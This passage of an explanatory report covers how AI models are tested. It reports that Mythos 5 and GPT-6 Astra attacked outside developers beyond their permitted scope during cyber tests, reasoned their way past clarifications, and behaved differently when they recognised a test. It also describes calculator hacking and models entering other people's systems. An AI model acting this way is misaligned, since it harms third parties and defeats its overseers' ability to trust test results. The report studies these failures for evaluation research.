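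It is less clear what the model thought its targets were. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosted the project. But the model still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack.

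### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the institute in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the model writes a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary, while another model simulated the results of its actions so nobody was at risk.

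The added information did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it answered more than half the time that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person, once it had about four clarifications.

A lack of information therefore does not seem to explain Mythos 5's behavior. If a developer had tested the model only by asking whether such an attack was acceptable, it would have given good answers, and the developer would have learned little about what it would do during a task.

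An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5's attack rate fell from 100% to 12%, or three of 25 runs. Three attacks despite a direct prohibition are still alarming. The ban appeared in the model's summary, and one in the user's own instructions might have worked better or worse.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. None of its clearly invalid arguments concluded that the maintainer was real. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task,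 but this remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training data.

### Do the newer models behave better?

The replay covered only one incident, so the institute also wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether the behaviour was more general. In these challenges, an agent might have an incentive to attack an outsider's software. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

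| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
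| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored 0% for different reasons. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it met or expected an obstacle, so it might have attacked an easier target. Opus 5.5 stopped mostly because, in its reasoning, it judged the attack out of scope or harmful, which is what a developer would want.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did, but they also recognised the test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs while working, but identified such a test 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The later models' better behaviour could come from better training, from recognising the test, or from both. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.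 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, which they were, and it may have attacked more freely for that reason. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that this may explain some of the behaviour but still find it concerning. The instructions named the permitted targets, and the model's attacks went beyond them even if the targets weren't real.

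Their study also shows how much the details of a test matter. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks from GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence to rule out anything not listed as in scope cut attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In those scenarios, the model asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, an automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. The reply didn't fit the question, and a person might have read it the same way, but that excuse is weaker in the runs where the model had already noted that the message was automatic.

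Misbehaviour still matters when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model may be wrong about being in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were online, and they gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Models also mistake real work for a simulation without being told that it is one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card (the safety report published with a model) in which 0.76% of the company's internal traffic showed simulation awareness, although the work was real.

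### Tests built from real usage

One response to evaluation awareness is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, remove names and other identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If 12 replies in 100,000 deceive the user about a tool, the forecast is that the new model will do this at the same rate after release. The developer can then run the same check on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

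This largely removed the clues that the model was being tested. On all three measures of test awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulated conversations were within 2.6 times its rates in real ones. In the standard alignment tests, explicit statements about being evaluated were at least 67 times as common as in real use.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of harmful content that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

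For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, which they could fix.

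Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. The researchers had another model imitate the results of those actions, using copies of the original code and records of earlier work. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Before the researchers supplied the code and records, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

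Ordinary conversations contain few extreme situations. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Past conversations also come from people using an older model, so they can't show what users will attempt with a more capable one. Developers therefore still need hard, artificial tests, including those that models most easily recognise as tests.

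Testers without private data can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to detect a large change in a common problem.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to give the model an obvious test but stop it from acting on its recognition that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers can look for the pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then weaken that pattern during the test. If misbehaviour rises, the earlier good result depended on the model recognising the test.

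In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tested whether adjusting a model's internal activity could make it behave during a test as it does in normal use. They knew what to look for, because they had trained the model to add a harmless kind of note to its code when its surroundings looked like a test, and to do so less in normal use. With the adjustment, the model wrote code as it did in normal use, even when the signs of a test were still there. They had found the adjustment in a copy of the model from before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing beforehand what the model would hide.

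Anthropic did something similar before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the model's system card, weakening patterns linked to recognising tests made the model misbehave more often in some tests, so its original scores on those tests had been somewhat too good.

A rise in misbehaviour is easier to interpret than no change, which could mean that the model behaves well regardless or that the researchers weakened the wrong pattern. Weakening a pattern can also damage other abilities, so researchers need to compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. The method could still help explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the supply-chain scenarios. Researchers would weaken the model's recognition of tests, repeat the runs and count the attacks. They would need access to the model's internal activity, which Anthropic controls.

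## Testing by outsiders

Independent testers did not build the system and do not gain from its release, but they can still depend on the developer. The developer may pay them, choose their tests, limit what they can see, or decide what they may publish.

Each kind of dependence weakens the evidence differently. If the vendor of a sepsis alarm pays for the test, the tester may be lenient in the hope of more work. If the vendor chooses the tests, it can supply the records on which the alarm does best. A tester who sees only the alerts may discover that the alarm misses sepsis in older patients without finding out why. If the vendor can stop publication, other hospitals may never hear about the problem.

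### Three hard cases

This table shows typical arrangements for three kinds of tester, though contracts vary.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Depth of access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the vendor | The vendor | Both, under the contract | Often deep | Usually the vendor |
| University team under a confidentiality agreement | A public grant | The team | Whatever the agreement allows | The team, after the vendor's review |
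| Government body with voluntary access | Taxpayers | The government | Whatever the developer offers | The government, apart from trade secrets |

An auditor hired by a vendor can gain from a release even if its fee is the same whatever it finds, because a pleased vendor may hire it again. Evidence from pollution control suggests that this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.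 The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment. AI developers could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a fund and letting someone else pick the auditor.

The university team has no such incentive, and a confidentiality agreement need not compromise its work. A vendor has good reasons to protect patients' records and its own code, but the agreement becomes a problem if it lets the vendor veto the whole publication. Suppose ten teams test sepsis alarms and four find serious faults. If vendors block three of those four reports, readers see seven reports with only one critical, so the share with serious faults appears to be 14% instead of 40%, even though every published sentence is true. The teams are independent, but readers can't treat the published reports as a fair sample unless they can at least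 find out which reviews took place.

A government body chooses its own tests and makes no profit from a release, so it fits the definition of an outsider. However, a developer with a worrying model can decline to submit it for testing. A body that wants to keep its access also has a reason to soften its criticism, and it may want its own country's developers to succeed.

Developers have started to set criteria of their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. It names Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, as one of the evaluators. Accenture probably earns only a small part of its income from that work, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. But it gains when a new model comes out, so it would fail the stricter definition.

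### Does independence change the results?

The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined research comparing drug and device studies by funding source, and found that company-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked. These studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, so a careful reader could not have spotted the difference from their methods alone. Companies may compare their products with weak ones or leave bad results unpublished. They may also be good at picking promising products to study, which would not be a fault.

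Independent studies of medical AI are fairly scarce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence on 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye and are approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Seven (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence of how well they work, and eight more had a single validation study. The review found 131 studies, of which about 50 (38%) were independent of the manufacturer.

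Of the other 81 studies, 80 had a co-author affiliated with the manufacturer, but only 14 had direct funding from it. A reader who checked only for direct funding would have counted 117 of the 131 studies (89%) as independent.

A hospital would also struggle to use the studies that do exist. Only 27% reported which version of the model they tested, so a buyer often can't tell whether a good result applies to the product on sale. Only ten compared two or more products directly. Regulators' files are little help. Ong and colleagues could find details of the main trials behind an approval only from the FDA, and just three of the 36 products had US approval.

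The review did not compare the results of independent studies with those of the manufacturers, so it can't show that the manufacturers' figures are too favorable. They may be, since the Epic sepsis model performed much worse in Michigan than Epic had documented.

### Government testing of frontier models

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests the most advanced general-purpose models. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A government tester's priorities can therefore change after an election, even if the tester is independent of developers.

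CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements let the government test models before and after public release. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers find out what the models are capable of.

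The agreements cover a narrow set of risks. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes their purpose as understanding what frontier models can do and what that means for national security. A model could pass all of these tests and still give bad medical advice, for example about chest pain.

President Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. It covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers can choose whether to take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its deadline that summer.

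*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the order's stages. National security agencies first build a benchmark whose tests and threshold are both classified. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, get early access.

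Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some expert red teaming, but not for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. The limit is an understandable compromise in a voluntary scheme, since a developer that expects a long delay can decline to take part.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of a Telegraph story, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but had withdrawn the request by 11 October. Neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. If the Telegraph is right, a request from the US government was enough to threaten testing that the institute and the developers had both agreed to.

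### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, objects that Executive Order 14409 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside experts able to catch a mistake. If the benchmark left out attacks on hospital equipment, for example, a model that excelled at them could fall below the threshold, and the director's office would see nothing wrong.

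There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Attackers would learn from a published benchmark which abilities the government fears, and perhaps which systems it considers weak. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, or train them to do badly on those tasks to avoid the designation. But a hospital can keep its test records from a vendor and still publish its pass mark for others to dispute.

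A benchmark that must be kept secret should still be checked, though by fewer people. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add time and expense, but the Federation thinks this is manageable because the contracts already exist.

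The centres in the proposal are independent of AI developers but less so of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the source of much of their money. One centre on the Federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, is sponsored by the NSA itself. It would be awkward for that centre to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong, so one with a different sponsor would be a better choice.

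The Federation also wants NIST to write public criteria for trusted partners. That should be easier to accept, because a company can learn how to qualify without learning anything about the tests.

### METR's review of a risk report

Outsiders can also examine a developer's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The report focused on AI research, which Anthropic said it understood best and used as an early sign of whether a model could automate other fields.

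METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the non-profit checked this argument. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team non-public documents, including the questions from a staff survey and some results of its monitoring for faster progress. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its final versions on 27 April. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact or veto the review, but it did neither. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

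Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the crucial question, it reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR had several objections to the survey:

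- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If every employee had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same, and nobody would call 40% very low.
- The wording may have nudged people. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and not the others. METR had no sign of strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
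- METR's own trials of AI tools had left it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". Outsiders could hardly have found this without access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in early March, stated that all five had changed their answers to "no". Only later correspondence with Anthropic revealed the mistake.

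Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because METR thought a model could speed up AI progress enough to bring the same risks as full automation without fully automating AI research. For example, a model might run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its own measurements of the model helped persuade it, as did months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Evidence from public use is little help in deciding whether to release a model, because it becomes available only after release.

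### What Anthropic changed

METR published two versions of the review. The second dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the unanswered question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Those edits would make the account of the survey accurate without strengthening the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

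The earlier review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, shows more clearly how a developer changed its case. METR received the full report on 11 February, asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones. One of these two significant objections was that Anthropic had looked for the source of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although other stages of training might also produce them.

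METR still had other objections after the revision. It thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the artificial tests in Anthropic's alignment assessment, which made good behaviour in them weak evidence. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10%.

Private information sometimes gave the reviewers new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had faults too.

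A developer's claim to have fixed a problem also needs checking. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified that.

### More access and more redactions

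By autumn 2026, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. According to Bot Mutiny, METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

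Readers can't check much of the basis for that estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

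| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | Dates | Non-public material | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report | 11 February to 4 March | The full report and answers to METR's questions | Some detail in one minor objection |
| Automated research, February report | 6 March to 27 April | Survey questions, monitoring results and an internal review | Nothing |
| Pace of AI progress | 12 August to 29 October | Interviews, and internal data on computing power, staff and AI use | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

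Testers with deeper access see more confidential information that they can't publish, so their judgement is better informed but harder for anyone else to check. METR could at least say that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered, which is far better than letting readers assume they had seen everything.

Anthropic also kept some control over the questions, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid, because few people can do this work and developers want to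 hire them.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they assessed another part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described the result as relatively lightweight. Both are "external reviews", so a buyer or journalist who sees that phrase should ask what the reviewers could see.

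Google, Meta and OpenAI have taken part in similar work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks them and Anthropic for giving it more access and editorial independence than it had in earlier outside evaluations. METR still negotiates the terms with each company, and it wants such assessments to become regular practice across the industry.

### A standard method for outside reviewers

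METR had to develop much of its method as it went along, which a housing agency or a small hospital could hardly do. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a reusable method that they call assurance. They use a distinction from accounting between assurance and audit. An audit checks a system's outputs for failures to comply with rules, usually after release. Assurance also examines how developers build the system, can start before they write any code, and aims to help them improve it.

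Their prototype has four parts. A chart sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life. The reviewer uses a set of interview questions to ask each of those people, from managers to the communities affected, whether they met their responsibilities. A "maturity matrix" describes good practice at every stage, so that the reviewer can rate both the process and the results. The last part is a template for the final report, with recommendations.

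The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that labels business documents for a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. The researchers report early signs that the method is usable in very different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. The trials also suggested that reviewers need some freedom to adapt the method, and that the stage at which they join a project matters.

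This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the method also carried out both trials, so an ordinary reviewer might find it harder to use. The six experts judged how useful it seemed, which is a weaker test than using it. Kim and colleagues concede that a one-off audit might find similar problems, but they argue that a standard method has other advantages, such as letting people compare systems. They also assume that a better process leads to a better system, which is plausible but untested in their work.

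Their definition of a third party is loose too. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which seems to include employees in other departments of the same company. Those employees might know the system well and write a useful report, but their salaries still depend on the company's sales.

Fault seeding could show whether the method finds more faults than an ordinary audit. Researchers could plant the same 20 faults in two copies of a housing tool. Some would be faults in the process, such as a missing record of who approved the scoring rule. One group of professional reviewers would use the prototype and another would work in its usual way. The comparison would be fairer if neither group included anyone who had helped design the method.

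## What domain experts change in a review

Domain expertise and independence are separate qualities, and a tester can have one without the other. A cardiologist on a vendor's payroll can still recognise bad advice about chest pain, which an outside tester with no medical training might miss. When a developer says that experts "reviewed" its system, the experts may have done any of five jobs, each of which can change something different.

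| Role | What a doctor might do for a chest-pain chatbot | What this can change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | Describe heart attacks that don't cause typical symptoms | What the test measures |
| Grading outputs | Mark each reply as safe or unsafe | The score |
| Attacking the system | Press the chatbot until it tells a patient to stay at home | The list of known faults |
| Criticising the method | Object that none of the test patients is over 80 | How far anyone can trust the score |
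| Advising on release | Recommend a delay | The decision, if someone with authority listens |

### Writing the test

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote criteria for judging the replies, and each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points. A criterion for chest pain might add ten points if the model tells the patient to call an ambulance, and another might subtract eight if it recommends an antacid. Such criteria reflect what a patient needs better than exam marks do.

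Experts can also write questions whose answers nobody has published. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked biologists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures they had used. They introduced realistic mistakes, described the failed results, and asked what had gone wrong. Other experts reviewed the questions, leaving 52 procedures with three questions each. OpenAI gave the test to 12 more PhD biologists and took the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold, and every model it tested scored below that.

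The models had also scored below experts on ProtocolQA, an older test that used published procedures, so the new questions didn't change OpenAI's conclusion. But if a later model does well on them, its success will be harder to dismiss as memorization.

### Grading the replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. They compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o:

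| Subject of the conversation | Sample size | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms such as psychosis or mania | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

These are relative changes, so their significance depends on the starting rate. A 52% fall could be from 40% of replies to 19%, or from 4% to 2%. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so neither would be the rate in ordinary use. Some of the 170 clinicians also wrote ideal replies for the project. OpenAI does not say whether the same people did the rating, but if they did, they were partly marking their own work.

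The clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Whether that label is right depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance.

### Why 85% agreement can be poor

Suppose two clinicians rate 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Both call the same 80 safe and the same five unsafe, so they agree on 85% of the replies. Of the other 15, the first clinician alone calls eight safe, and the second alone calls seven safe.

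But the first clinician called 88 replies safe and the second called 87 safe. Two people who handed out "safe" that often without reading anything would still agree on most replies:

0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812

Cohen's kappa measures how far the clinicians got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

(0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is low here because both clinicians called only five replies unsafe, out of 20 that at least one of them did. A developer will therefore fix five replies if both clinicians must object, or 20 if one objection is enough.

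Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. If the clinicians had agreed on 45 safe replies and 40 unsafe ones, and split the remaining 15 as before, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.70. The same applies to OpenAI's figures. At 75% agreement, kappa is 0.5 if each clinician objects to half the replies and about 0.22 if each objects to a fifth. Publishing the counts in all four categories would be more useful, because readers could then calculate whichever measure they need.

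### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising on examples.

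The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation for each quality, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly treat anything under 0.40 as poor.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", which measured how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

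Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but coherent ideas of good care. Rater A worried mainly that a reply could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. Rater C thought that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another. On this view, averaging their scores produces a 3 that none of them would defend, and more discussion would only pressure someone to give up a reasonable position.

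That is convincing about boundaries, but the disagreement doesn't have to stay in the scores. A developer could replace the single rating with two yes-or-no questions about whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. All three psychiatrists would probably give the same answers. They would still disagree about whether every reply needs the reminder, but that is a policy decision that someone can make openly instead of hiding it in an average.

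The study provides weaker evidence for another of its claims, that experts disagree most where the stakes are highest. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The paper also describes the harm scale inconsistently. It says that 5 is the best score on every quality, but later treats Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that they saw more danger.

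### Error, missing information or a difference of judgement

Clinicians can agree much more than this, even about suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a benchmark called VERA-MH. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three rating each conversation. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77.

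The form probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and they received feedback between batches. They may have agreed partly because they had learned the same way of rating. The two studies also used different statistics and different kinds of conversation, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.087 does not measure how much a good form improves agreement.

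*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed a much larger dataset, 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a reply met a written criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. The identity of the grader explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. The physicians were therefore about equally strict overall, unlike the three psychiatrists, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about a written criterion leaves less room for a personal standard.

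The reanalysis also separates uncertainty in the medicine itself from uncertainty that arises because the user left something out. Other physicians had already labelled many of the conversations this way.

| Type of conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

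Physicians seem able to agree on how to handle a question that medicine can't answer. They disagree more when they have to guess at missing facts. For example, one physician may picture a healthy student with chest pain while another pictures a 60-year-old smoker. Test designers can reduce this disagreement by adding the missing details, unless the test is meant to check whether the chatbot asks for them. But the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

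Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual experts being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at the same borderline breast samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Researchers can detect this by having clinicians rate some replies twice without telling them. A clinician who contradicts their own earlier rating has probably made a mistake or found the case too close to call, whereas two clinicians who each repeat their own differing ratings really do disagree. Neither the psychiatrist study nor HealthBench included such a check, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement is error.

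### Attacking the system and imagining a novice

An expert attacker can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI trained away the safeguards in one version and gave it extra training in biology. It then hired SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, to test this version, partly by hand. OpenAI reported that SecureBio found it generally better at the tasks than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison, but less reliable than OpenAI's own o3.

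This mattered because OpenAI wanted to know whether the release would give the public new abilities. During the work, two more Chinese models came out. OpenAI ran the later comparisons itself and found these models competitive with its retrained model, so the question the experts had carefully answered had changed within weeks.

OpenAI also uses experts for work it distinguishes from red teaming. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biologists who tried their own scenarios on models that would answer any request, then scored how much the answers would help an expert and a beginner. Experts are likely to notice a missing step, but they may have forgotten what beginners find difficult. Their scores are quicker to collect than results from a laboratory trial with real novices, but less reliable.

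### Twenty-two recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, to criticise its method for retraining the model. If the retraining was too weak, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that nobody could make the model dangerous. The reviewers read a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

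Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR (2025) published its own account, which gives a slightly different picture of its share:

| | Recommendations from METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
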